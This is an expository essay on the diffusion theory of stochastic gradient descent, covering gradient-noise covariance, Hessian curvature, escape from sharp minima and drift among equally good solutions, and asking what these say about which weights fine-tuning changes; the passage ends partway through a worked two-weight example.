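# The diffusion theory of stochastic gradient descent and what it says about which parameters fine-tuning changes

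## Gradient noise, curvature and the diffusion equation

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its many variants. A network consists of numbers called weights, or parameters. A toy network has a few thousand, and a large language model can have more than a hundred billion. The goal of training is to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are poor. At each step, SGD calculates a small change to the weights that would lower the loss, and makes it. Using every training example at every step would take too much computation, so SGD uses a small random batch, which makes the direction of each step slightly wrong.

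The diffusion theory of SGD describes the effect of those errors mathematically. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides downhill on a surface whose height is the loss, while random kicks push it around. Physicists worked out equations for such particles in the first half of the twentieth century. In these equations, where the particle goes depends on the slope and curvature of the surface and on the size and direction of the kicks.

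If we know the noise and the curvature, can we predict which weights and behaviours a training run will change? The question matters most in practice for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on narrower data or a new objective, because anyone who has the starting weights can measure the noise and the curvature before the run begins.

### The noise in one step

Write θ for the list of all the weights, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and L(θ) for the average loss over all N examples. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of L, one per weight. SGD draws B examples at random (B is the batch size), computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the weights against it by a factor η, the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error ξ, the gradient noise, so the update at step k reads

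θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ

Every example is equally likely to be selected, so the noise ξ averages to zero. Its spread varies by direction and is described by the noise covariance C, a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Each diagonal entry gives the variance of the noise in one weight's gradient, and each off-diagonal entry measures how the noise in two weights' gradients varies together.

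C shrinks as the batch grows, for the same reason that a poll of more people has a smaller error. The gradient on a single example differs from the average by ∇ℓᵢ − ∇L. Call the covariance of that difference S:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ

The noise in a batch is the mean of B such differences. If the draws are independent, their sum has covariance BS. Dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², so the batch noise has covariance C = S/B. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical error.

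Real training usually goes through the data without repeats, which makes the noise slightly smaller. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) uses the factor N/B − 1 instead of N/B, so the noise is zero when a batch contains the whole training set. The correction is negligible when B is much smaller than N.

### Curvature and its spectrum

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a point θ* where the gradient is zero, the loss is approximately

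L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

Because H is symmetric, the weight space has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigendirections, and H acts along each one as a single number λ, its eigenvalue. Moving a distance x along an eigendirection changes the loss by ½λx². With λ = 10, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05. With λ = 0.001, the same move raises it by 0.000005. Directions with large λ are sharp, and those with λ near zero are flat. A direction with λ exactly zero is degenerate, and a negative λ means that the loss falls on both sides.

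An eigendirection is usually a mixture of many weights, which matters for predicting which weights will change. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested how far curvature stays within layers. They computed the effect of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen language model's Hessian on a random vector, then repeated the computation keeping only the curvature inside each of the 28 layers. The two results differed by 94 per cent on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, the similarity was about 0.004. These results give little reason to expect a sharp direction to lie within one layer, let alone one weight.

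The spectrum, or full list of eigenvalues, has a characteristic shape in trained networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed it exactly for a network of about 5,000 weights and found many eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones separate from the rest. They also trained small classifiers on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 classes, and each time the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same shape in an image classifier with 28 million weights. The spectra of language models have at least roughly the same shape. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report a few large eigenvalues and very many near-zero ones, following a power law. Granziol and Juarev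 see isolated large eigenvalues in Pythia, a family of open research models.

Why so many near zero? Suppose the network has one output f. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss on one example splits into two parts:

∇²ℓ = ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

For each example, the first part curves the loss only along ∇f. N examples therefore give at most N curved directions, and in a network with more weights than examples, this part is exactly zero in the many remaining directions. Sagun and colleagues argued that one can ignore the second part near a minimum, provided that ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated across the examples. But Papyan measured both parts and found that the second was never negligible in his networks and produced most of the bulk near zero. Most of the flat directions therefore have some curvature, and some still curve slightly downwards after hundreds of passes through the data.

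A trained network also may not be at a minimum of the loss someone cares about. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, evaluated on a standard set of Wikipedia text. They call their plot of the eigenvalues only indicative (the computation ran for ten iterations, on 64-token sequences), but fine-tuning often starts in this position, with weights that suit one loss and a new loss that still decreases steeply in some directions.

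### From steps to a diffusion

Discrete steps are awkward to analyse, so the theory replaces them with continuous motion. It treats each training step as lasting a time η, so k steps take time t = kη. A particle with velocity −∇L then moves by −η∇L in one step, which is the downhill part of the update.

The random part takes slightly more care. The kick −ηξ has covariance η²C. The standard mathematical source of continuous noise is Brownian motion W, a path built from endless tiny independent Gaussian kicks, whose displacement over a time η has variance η in each coordinate. To turn that into a covariance of η²C, one multiplies it by a matrix whose square is ηC, because ηC times η is η²C. The result is the diffusion approximation:

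dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηC(θ)) dW

Here dθ is the change in the weights during a short time dt. The drift term, −∇L dt, moves the weights steadily downhill on the loss. The term dW is an independent Gaussian step with variance dt in every coordinate, and the matrix square root √(ηC) scales it to match the gradient noise, so the steps are larger in noisier directions. The learning rate η appears only in the noise term. If η shrinks towards zero while t stays fixed, the noise vanishes and only smooth descent remains.

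Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, derive the equation for uniform noise using a Taylor expansion in the learning rate η that keeps only terms of order 1 and √η. Some papers scale time differently. For example, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat one step as one unit of time, which multiplies the drift by an extra η and changes nothing else of substance.

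The equation assumes that gradient noise is Gaussian, which is disputed. A batch gradient is an average, so the central limit theorem suggests that its noise should be close to Gaussian, but Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that the noise has much heavier tails, with rare, extremely large values. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, replied that this evidence pooled the noise values of different weights in a single batch. When they looked across batches, in a small network trained on handwritten digits, the noise looked Gaussian, and they report that this holds for batches larger than 16. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, regard the question as open, but point out that the approximation only needs noise without strong skew or unbounded moments, not exactly Gaussian noise.

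Up to a fixed time, the average of any reasonably behaved function of the weights over many SGD runs differs from its average over many solutions of the diffusion equation by at most a constant times the learning rate η. This bound doesn't apply to the path of any single run. Because the constant can be large, the bound also doesn't guarantee that the approximation is accurate at the learning rates people actually use, where it sometimes fails.

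Averages over runs have their own equation. Imagine a million copies of one training run that start from the same weights and differ only in their random batches. The copies form a cloud in weight space, and P(θ, t) is its density at the point θ at time t. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the cloud moves:

∂P/∂t = ∇·(P∇L) + (η/2) Σᵢⱼ ∂²(CᵢⱼP)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

The first term on the right moves the cloud downhill. The second spreads it out, fastest in the directions where the noise is largest. When the two balance, the cloud stops changing even though every copy keeps moving. For noise with unit variance in all directions and at all points, Shi and colleagues give the balanced cloud's density as proportional to exp(−2L/η). This is the Gibbs distribution from physics, with the learning rate in the role of temperature. But SGD's noise is far from uniform, and the balance it reaches depends on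 how C relates to H.

### Why the noise resembles the curvature

For log loss, which is used to train most classifiers and language models, a short argument connects C and H, even though C comes from first derivatives on individual examples and H from second derivatives of the average. Log loss is ℓ = −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y given the input x.

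Start near a minimum. There ∇L is close to zero, so each example's deviation from the average gradient is simply its own gradient, and

C ≈ (1/B) · (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ

Now differentiate −log p twice:

−∇² log p = (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ − (∇²p)/p

The left side is one example's contribution to H, and the first term on the right is the same product of gradients that appears in C. Averaging over all possible labels, with each label weighted by the probability p that the network assigns to it, removes the last term. The weight p cancels the p in the denominator and leaves the sum of ∇²p over all labels, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The average second derivative on the left side therefore equals the average product of gradients. Both are the Fisher information matrix, F.

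The labels in a training set come from the data and not from the network. If the network's probabilities match those in the data, the two kinds of average agree, and then C ≈ F/B and H ≈ F. Therefore

C ≈ H/B

The derivation has used quite a lot:

1. The loss is log loss, in natural logarithms.
2. The weights are close to a point where the full gradient is zero.
3. The network's label probabilities equal those of the process that produced the data.
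4. There are enough examples for averages over the training set to stand in for averages over that process.
5. Each batch is a small, independent draw from the data.

The third matters most. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), an early source for the link between C and H, states that the Hessian and the Fisher information are exactly equal only at the true parameter, meaning the weights that reproduce the real probabilities, and approximately equal nearby. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, consider the conditions unlikely to hold in practice. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, go further and argue that the match fails at any finite weights. Each image in an ordinary training set has one fixed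 label, so matching the data would mean giving that label probability 1, which a standard classifier reaches only as its weights grow to infinity. I expect this objection to be weaker for text, where the same opening words can continue in many ways, though any one training passage shows only one continuation.

The link can fail, for example, when we estimate the mean of some numbers x by minimising the average of ½(x − θ)². The Hessian is 1 whatever the numbers are, while the noise covariance is their variance divided by B. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) points out, for the general version of this case, that the two can differ even with infinite data. Apart from the factor 1/B, they agree only if the variance is 1, which is what we assume when we treat the squared loss as a log loss.

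As Zhang and colleagues note, the first assumption, C ≈ H/B, depends on the scale of the loss, because doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C. If C equalled H/B with log loss measured in natural units, switching to bits would make C 44 per cent larger than H/B.

Still, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of C and those of H/B in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Later measurements on other networks depart from simple proportionality. It seems fair to treat C ≈ H/B as an idealisation that captures the main tendency, which is that SGD noise is largest in the directions where the loss is most sensitive.

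### How far the noise carries the weights

Take one eigendirection with curvature λ > 0. Let x be the distance from the minimum along it and c the variance of the gradient noise in it. The slope at x is λx, so the diffusion equation reduces to

dx = −λx dt + √(ηc) dW

This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the motion of a particle on a noisy spring. Let v be the variance of x over many runs. The pull towards the minimum shrinks every displacement at rate λ and so shrinks the variance at rate 2λ, while the kicks add ηc per unit of time:

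dv/dt = −2λv + ηc

The variance stops changing when the two terms cancel, at

v = ηc/(2λ)

Mandt and colleagues derive the version for all directions at once, explicitly assuming that the loss is quadratic and the noise is constant over the region the weights move through. Solving the original step-by-step update without the diffusion approximation gives ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ)). The two answers agree when ηλ is far below 2, which is not always true in practical training.

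If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the flat directions would wander furthest. With λ = 0.001 the variance would be 10,000 times what it is with λ = 10. Now put in c = λ/B, the idealised SGD noise. The curvature cancels:

v = η(λ/B)/(2λ) = η/(2B)

The spread is the same for every λ because the pull back toward the minimum and the variance of the gradient noise both grow in proportion to λ. For η = 0.01 and B = 32, the variance v is 0.01/64, or about 0.000156, and the standard deviation is 0.0125.

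A cloud with the same variance along every perpendicular axis is round, so it has that variance along every other axis too, including the axes of single weights. In this idealised long run, noise alone displaces every weight by the same typical amount, so the result doesn't show which weights will change most. The same displacement raises the loss more in some directions than in others. The average rise along one direction is ½λv, or λη/(4B). With the numbers above, this is about 0.0008 for λ = 10 and less than a ten-millionth for λ = 0.001.

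The variance approaches its long-run value on a timescale of 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is five steps for λ = 10 but 50,000 for λ = 0.001, more than many fine-tuning runs take. The formula does not apply to a direction with λ = 0, because there is no pull along it and the idealised noise is zero.

### The linear scaling rule

The linear scaling rule follows from the diffusion equation without the Fisher argument. Since C = S/B, the batch size B and the learning rate η enter the equation only through ηC = (η/B)S, so increasing both by the same factor leaves the equation unchanged. Each step then covers more time, so the run needs proportionally fewer steps and passes through the data the same number of times. The rule lets engineers use large batches, which many machines can process in parallel.

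Krizhevsky in 2014 and Goyal and colleagues in 2017 found the rule by experiment. It also follows from adding up the noise over a training time T. The noise in each step has covariance η²S/B, and larger steps mean fewer of them, T/η in all, so the total is TηS/B, which depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. Theory at first seemed to contradict the rule because keeping the covariance of a single step constant suggests raising η only with the square root of B, as Hoffer and colleagues proposed. According to Malladi and colleagues, Jastrzębski and colleagues saw that the continuous equation settles the question.

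Smith and colleagues tested the rule directly. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures and, at each point where the usual schedule divided the learning rate by five, multiplied the batch size by five instead. The two schedules' loss curves were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data. The change cut the number of updates from about 80,000 to about 29,000, and starting with both the learning rate and the batch size five times larger cut it to under 6,500. Final test accuracies were 94.3, 94.4 and 94.5 per cent respectively. The researchers capped the batch at 5,120 pictures because the rule requires batches much smaller than the data set. This is good evidence that η/B governs how fast and how well such a network learns, but weaker evidence about where the weights end up, since two runs can have the same loss curve and finish with different weights.

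The rule is specific to SGD. Adam, the optimiser behind much language-model training, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that typical size is proportional to 1/√B, so the random part of each step has size about η whatever the batch size, while the useful part grows with √B. Malladi and colleagues show that keeping both the total drift and the total spread fixed then requires η to grow with √B, and that k steps correspond to a time kη² instead of kη. Smith and colleagues had also exchanged learning rate for batch size in direct proportion under Adam, and the curves still matched closely, so their experiment was probably too coarse to distinguish the two rules.

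## The view that noise drives training out of sharp minima

Networks trained with small batches often do better on new data than networks trained with large ones, even when both fit the training data equally well. One explanation is based on gradient noise, which is greater with small batches. The loss surface may have many minima, some in narrow, steep valleys and others in wide, gentle ones. If noisy steps knock the weights out of narrow valleys more easily than out of wide ones, training with small batches should tend to end in a wide valley. On this view, noise determines which minimum training ends in, and we can predict from the curvature which minima the weights will leave and in which directions.

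### From batch size to sharpness

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments on six networks trained on image and speech data. Each network was trained from five random starts with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Both versions fitted more than 98 per cent of the training data, but the large-batch versions scored between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points lower on test data. The researchers then searched a small box around each solution for the largest relative rise in loss, which was between 9 and 220 times larger for the large-batch solutions. Even around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of the dimensions.

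They also saved a small-batch run after each of its 100 passes through the data and continued from each saved point with large batches. Continuations from the first few passes ended at sharp points with poor test accuracy. Continuations from later passes ended at flatter points and did better, as if the small batches had already found a good valley and the large batches only had to descend into it. (These runs used Adam, so they are only indirect evidence about plain SGD.)

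Large-batch runs also make fewer updates per pass through the data. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that this was the real cause of the accuracy gap. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they found that the gap disappears when large-batch runs make enough updates. This weakens the link between batch size and test accuracy, but it is compatible with the view that noise drives training out of sharp minima, because more updates also give the weights more time to escape.

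In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues used the diffusion equation to calculate how likely SGD is to end in one minimum or another, with the ratio η/B setting the strength of the noise. Zhu and colleagues then showed, in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, that the direction of the noise also matters. Over a short time t, noise of variance c along a direction with curvature λ raises the average loss by ½ληct. A fixed total amount of noise therefore raises the loss fastest when concentrated in the sharpest directions.

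An experiment tested this on a network of 11,330 weights. Full-batch gradient descent first trained the network until it fitted 1,000 correctly labelled pictures of clothing and 200 with random labels. Training then continued from that sharp minimum with different kinds of noise. SGD escaped to a flatter region and gained test accuracy, and so did full-batch descent with artificial noise along the sharpest directions. Runs stayed trapped when the noise was uniform with the same total size, and also when it had SGD's variance in each weight but no correlation between weights. Escape in this network therefore depended on how the weights' noise varied together, so the noise in individual weights may not be enough to predict training.

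### Kramers' escape problem

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers studied how long a randomly jostled particle takes to escape a valley, as a model of chemical reactions. The easiest path to a neighboring valley crosses a saddle, a point where the surface falls away on both sides along the path and rises in every other direction. The saddle is ΔL higher than the bottom of the particle's valley. The particle spends nearly all its time near the bottom, until a rare run of kicks in the same direction carries it over the saddle.

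Xie and colleagues solved this problem for two kinds of noise. Let λ be the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction, and μ the size of the downward curvature at the saddle along the same direction. Their first theorem covers uniform noise and restates a known result from physics. If D is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time in each direction, the average escape time is

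τ = (2π/μ) √(−det H(b)/det H(a)) exp(ΔL/D)

where H(a) and H(b) are the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, and det is the determinant, the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. Only the height of the barrier appears in the exponential. The curvature of the valley enters through a square root.

Their second theorem covers SGD, with its noise covariance idealised as C ≈ H/B:

τ = (2π/μ) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/λ + (1 − s)/μ)]

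The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path. The curvature λ is now inside the exponential. Both times are in the units of the diffusion equation, so the number of training steps is τ/η.

The theorems share three assumptions:

1. The loss is quadratic near the minimum and near the saddle.
2. The valley is in quasi-equilibrium: a cloud of many runs settles into a steady shape inside the valley long before much of it leaks out.
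3. The noise is small compared with the barrier.

### How curvature gets into the exponent

The escape rate is the flow of probability over the saddle divided by the probability inside the valley. In quasi-equilibrium, the probability density falls with the loss L as exp(−(L − L(a))/T), where a is the bottom of the valley and T acts as a temperature. The density at the saddle is therefore smaller than at the bottom by a factor of exp(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the difference in loss between the two points, and the average time to escape is longer by a factor of about exp(ΔL/T).

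The temperature T equals D in every valley when the noise is uniform, but with SGD it is η/2 times the noise variance λ/B, or ηλ/(2B), so a sharp valley has a higher temperature than a flat one. Dividing ΔL by the SGD temperature gives 2BΔL/(ηλ), which is the exponent in the theorem when s = 1.

SGD's idealised noise gives the weights the same variance, η/(2B), in every valley, but the distance they must move to reach the barrier height ΔL, √(2ΔL/λ), is shorter where the curvature λ is larger. With η = 0.1, B = 32 and ΔL = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.04. The weights must then move 0.1, or 2.5 standard deviations, in a valley with curvature 10, and 0.32, or 8 standard deviations, in a valley with curvature 1. They therefore reach the barrier height fairly often in the sharper valley and almost never in the flatter one.

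The temperature changes between the valley and the saddle because their curvatures differ. As a rough approximation, Xie and colleagues apply the valley's temperature to a fraction s of the height and the saddle's temperature to the rest. They make a second approximation at the saddle, where the Hessian is negative along the escape direction. A variance can't be negative, so they use the absolute value of the curvature, although the argument for C ≈ H/B gives no reason to expect the variance to be proportional to it.

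With s = 0.5, μ = 10 and the same η, B and ΔL, the exponent in the SGD formula is 3.2 for a minimum of curvature 10, and SGD leaves after about 150 steps. For a minimum of curvature 1, the exponent is 17.6 and SGD needs about 2.8 × 10⁸ steps. Doubling the batch size to 64 raises the escape time for curvature 10 from about 150 steps to about 3,800. Under uniform noise, if the two minima differ only in their curvature along the escape direction, their escape times differ by a factor of √10, or about 3.

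The figure of 150 steps is a rough estimate. According to Xie and colleagues, the small-noise assumption works well when the barrier is more than six times the temperature, and here the ratio is 3.2. The contrast with uniform noise also depends on how many directions differ in sharpness. If ten directions were each ten times sharper, the determinant would make the escape times under uniform noise differ by a factor of 100,000.

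The SGD formula has no such determinant. Only the curvature along the escape direction matters, and most directions in a trained network have almost no curvature. Xie and colleagues conclude that selection among minima under SGD happens mostly within the few sharp directions.

Quasi-equilibrium is a strong assumption for a large network. Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime*, point out that a stationary distribution may not exist, and that reaching one can take a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. They avoid the assumption by using large deviation theory, which gives each path out of the valley a penalty that is larger for less likely paths, then finds the path with the smallest penalty. Escape still depends exponentially on B/η and on sharpness, but their exponent contains 1/√λ in place of 1/λ.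 The difference comes from their definition of the penalty, which weights each path by the inverse square root of C. The standard definition for this diffusion equation uses the inverse of C and would give 1/λ, so the two results may not disagree.

### The escape-time experiments

Xie and colleagues tested their formula on an artificial ten-dimensional function with known minima and saddles, and on small neural networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The networks sorted examples into two classes, using four public data sets on medieval manuscripts, banknotes, fetal heart recordings and electric motors. The researchers trained each network for 200 to 1,000 passes through the data to bring it near a minimum, then continued with SGD and counted the steps until it left the valley. They repeated this 100 times for each setting, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 per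 cent either side of the estimated rate.

The formula predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in B, in 1/η and in 1/k, where k is a factor that multiplies the curvature. The measurements fit a straight line in all three cases, for escape times from 50 to 100,000 steps. On the artificial function, the correlation was above 0.99. With added uniform noise, the escape rate rose only in proportion to k, as the first theorem predicts.

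The network experiments measure escape only indirectly. The researchers didn't know where the saddles were, so they counted a run as having escaped once any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. If the weights spread with variance η/(2B) around a minimum, the time to drift a distance d grows roughly as exp(d²B/η) even when there is no second valley. The network results for B and η therefore support the predicted spread of the weights, but only the artificial function tests the crossing of a real saddle.

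Another problem with the sharpness test is that it repeats the learning-rate test in different units. To multiply the curvature by k, Xie and colleagues replaced the loss f(θ) with f(√k θ) and resized the valley's boundary to match. If φ = √k θ, an SGD step on the new surface with learning rate η moves φ by −kη times the batch gradient of f, which is the same as a step on the old surface with learning rate kη. None of these experiments compares a sharp minimum with a flat one on the same loss surface, which is the comparison the theory is about.

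### Noise that grows with the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, keep the escape picture but change the noise. They start from squared loss, ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output and y the target. Its gradient on one example is (f − y)∇f, so the product of that gradient with itself is 2ℓ∇f∇fᵀ. If an example's loss ℓ is uncorrelated with ∇f∇fᵀ, the average over examples is 2L times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, which is approximately H near a minimum. Therefore

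C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H/B

The noise still follows the curvature, but it also rises and falls with the loss. At a minimum where every example has zero loss, every example's gradient is also zero, so SGD stops moving. The simpler approximation C ≈ H/B does not capture this, because the Hessian of a squared loss need not be zero there.

Noise that varies from place to place is awkward to analyse. Mori and colleagues remove the variation by measuring time on a clock that runs at a speed proportional to the current loss. On that clock the noise is constant, and the weights move down the slope of log L instead of L. What decides escape is then the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum:

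escape rate ∝ [L(b)/L(a)]^−(B/(ηλ) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of directions with large curvature. This formula is a power law in the ratio, whereas the one from Xie and colleagues is exponential in the difference.

Suppose two minima both have curvature 10 and a barrier of 0.05, but the first has a loss of 0.1 and the second 0.01. With η = 0.1, B = 32 and n = 10, the power is 28. The saddle's loss is 1.5 times that of the first minimum and 6 times that of the second. This divides the escape rate by about 85,000 (1.5²⁸) for the first and by about 6 × 10²¹ (6²⁸) for the second. Xie and colleagues' formula gives the two minima the same escape time.

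Each additional sharp direction also makes a minimum easier to leave. In the theory, a minimum is unstable once the number of sharp directions, n, reaches 2(B/(ηλ) + 1), which is 66 in this example. SGD should therefore favour minima with few sharp directions as well as those with low curvature.

Mori and colleagues measured the noise in two image classifiers trained with squared loss and found it roughly proportional to the loss late in training, though not early on. They report that the proportionality also seems to hold for log loss. To test the escape rate, they timed how long SGD took to raise the loss to a chosen multiple of its starting value, averaging over 100 runs. In linear regression, where they could set n exactly, the times followed the predicted powers. They then trained a ten-unit network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and again found a power law. The largest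 Hessian eigenvalue was 95.6, and the predicted power matched when they set n to 9, a value they picked because it fitted, although the spectrum had suggested about 10. These tests, too, measure climbs to a given loss rather than crossings between valleys. Still, loss-dependent noise seems a clear improvement for squared loss, and it means we can't predict how long the weights will stay behind a barrier from its height alone.

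### Hopping early, then freezing

The most direct evidence that SGD changes valleys comes from an experiment in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network on handwritten digits using SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50. At a series of checkpoints, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. This has no gradient noise, so the copy should slide to the bottom of whichever valley it was in. The experiment is a cleaner version of Keskar and colleagues' continuation test, which used large batches that still carry some noise.

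Copies from early checkpoints ended at sharp points with relatively high test loss, while copies from later checkpoints ended at flatter points with lower test loss. The researchers compared all the endpoints at step 2,000, counting steps both before and after the switch, so the later copies had not trained for longer. The trend held on average over 20 repeats.

To find out when the run settled, Yang and colleagues compared the test images that different copies got wrong. Copies from early checkpoints could make quite different mistakes, but from some point on, all copies made nearly the same ones. They call this point the freezing time. In most settings, it came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. The endpoints became steadily flatter up to the freezing time and changed much less afterwards.

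They repeated the measurement for learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500. When η/B was larger, freezing came later in diffusion time (the number of steps multiplied by η) and the final minima were flatter. Test accuracy hardly changed, so flatness made little practical difference on this easy task.

The finding helps with a puzzle in the escape theory. A run that moved between two valleys forever would spend time in each in proportion to that valley's escape time. In the earlier example with B = 32, SGD would spend about 1.8 million times as long in the flat valley as in the sharp one. Halving the batch size to 16 doubles the noise variance and cuts that ratio to about 1,300. In equilibrium, more noise therefore weakens the bias toward flat minima, which is the opposite of what Keskar and colleagues saw.

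Yang and colleagues resolve this with a model of two valleys that begin as one and separate as training proceeds. Both become flatter over time while the barrier between them rises. The run hops easily between the valleys at first, but later it stops and stays in whichever one it is in. Stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley at any given stage, but it also keeps the run hopping until a later stage, when that preference has grown stronger. In the model, the second effect is larger.

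If this is right, the network settles on a minimum early, while barriers are low and gradients large, which is when the small-noise and quasi-equilibrium assumptions are weakest. The long waits in Kramers' formula would then describe a later part of training, when little is happening. The experiment gives good evidence that early noise affects where a small network ends up, but weaker evidence that the network hops over barriers. The researchers found barriers on straight lines between the endpoints of independent runs, but a curved route might avoid them, and two copies can make different mistakes without any barrier between them. Flat minima also have a rival explanation, based on the stability of finite steps, although Yang and colleagues argue that their mechanism works even when every valley is stable.

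### Sharpness depends on the parametrisation

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh and colleagues objected to using sharpness to explain good performance on new data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 changes the curvature of the loss without changing any of the network's outputs.

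A network with two positive weights shows that minima can differ in sharpness and still perform equally well. Let its output be w₁w₂x, and train it on one example with x = 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At these minima, the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and about 100 at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The second minimum is about 50 times sharper, but the two networks perform equally well because they give identical outputs for every x.

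Rescaling the weights can change the Hessian's eigenvalues without changing the function the network computes. This refutes any general claim that sharp minima perform worse, at least when sharpness means the raw size of those eigenvalues. SGD could still leave sharp minima faster, because it updates w₁ and w₂ directly, and rescaling them changes its gradients and noise. But training could also move the network from a sharp point to a flat one without changing the function, so a change in weights doesn't always mean a change in behaviour.

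Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this rescaling accounts for part of the increase in flatness during their full-batch continuations. They argue that it affects all continuations similarly and so can't explain why later ones end up flatter. A stronger reply is that the continuations' endpoints also differed in test loss and in which images they misclassified, and rescaling alone can't change either.

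### Paths without barriers

Kramers' problem is about crossing a barrier, but there may be no barrier between good minima. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the minima of trained image classifiers. If such paths are common, SGD may be able to move from one good solution to another without crossing a barrier.

Xie and colleagues reply that SGD can't make much use of these paths. Where the loss is exactly flat along a path, C ≈ H/B makes the noise along it zero, so the weights don't diffuse that way and have to cross saddles instead. This argument relies on C ≈ H/B holding exactly, but measured noise only roughly follows the curvature. It also leaves out the noise across the path. A valley with a level floor can still be narrow in one place and wide in another. In the two-weight example, the sharpness falls from 100 to 2 along the curve w₁w₂ =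 1 while the loss stays at zero. If noise across such a valley can push the weights along its floor, SGD could reach flatter weights without escaping from a minimum.

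## The view that noise moves a network among equally good solutions

If a network with a million weights fits 10,000 target numbers exactly, its weights satisfy 10,000 equations. That normally leaves 990,000 directions in which the weights can move without spoiling the fit, so the best solutions form a connected surface instead of isolated points. A large network may have several such surfaces, though Draxler and colleagues' low-loss paths suggest that many solutions are connected. On this view, noise matters mainly because it moves the weights slowly along the surface after the loss has stopped falling. This movement takes far fewer steps than an escape because the weights don't have to cross a barrier.

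### Two weights whose product is 1

The smallest example is the two-weight network from the last section, whose solutions lie on the curve uv = 1 if we call its weights u and v. Now add label noise: at each step, replace the target 1 with 1 + ε, where ε is a fresh random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The residual r = uv − (1 + ε) is the error at that step, and the loss is ½r². Its slope is rv in the direction of u and ru in the direction of v, so SGD makes the changes

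u → u − ηrv, v → v − ηru

If we square both new weights and subtract, the terms containing 2ηruv cancel and leave

u² − v² → (u² − v²)(1 − η²r²)

The kicks across the curve average to zero because ε is positive as often as it is negative. But the change in the imbalance u² − v² depends on r², which is never negative, so kicks in either direction shrink the imbalance.

Suppose training starts at u = 2 and v = 0.5, with η = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. On the curve, r² averages about σ² = 0.25, so each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about 0.000625, and the imbalance halves in about 1,100 steps. The true number is slightly lower because uv fluctuates around 1, which adds to the residual. On the curve, the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, is u² + v².

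| Steps | u | v | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 1,100 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 2.74 |
| 2,200 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.21 |
| 3,300 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 2.05 |

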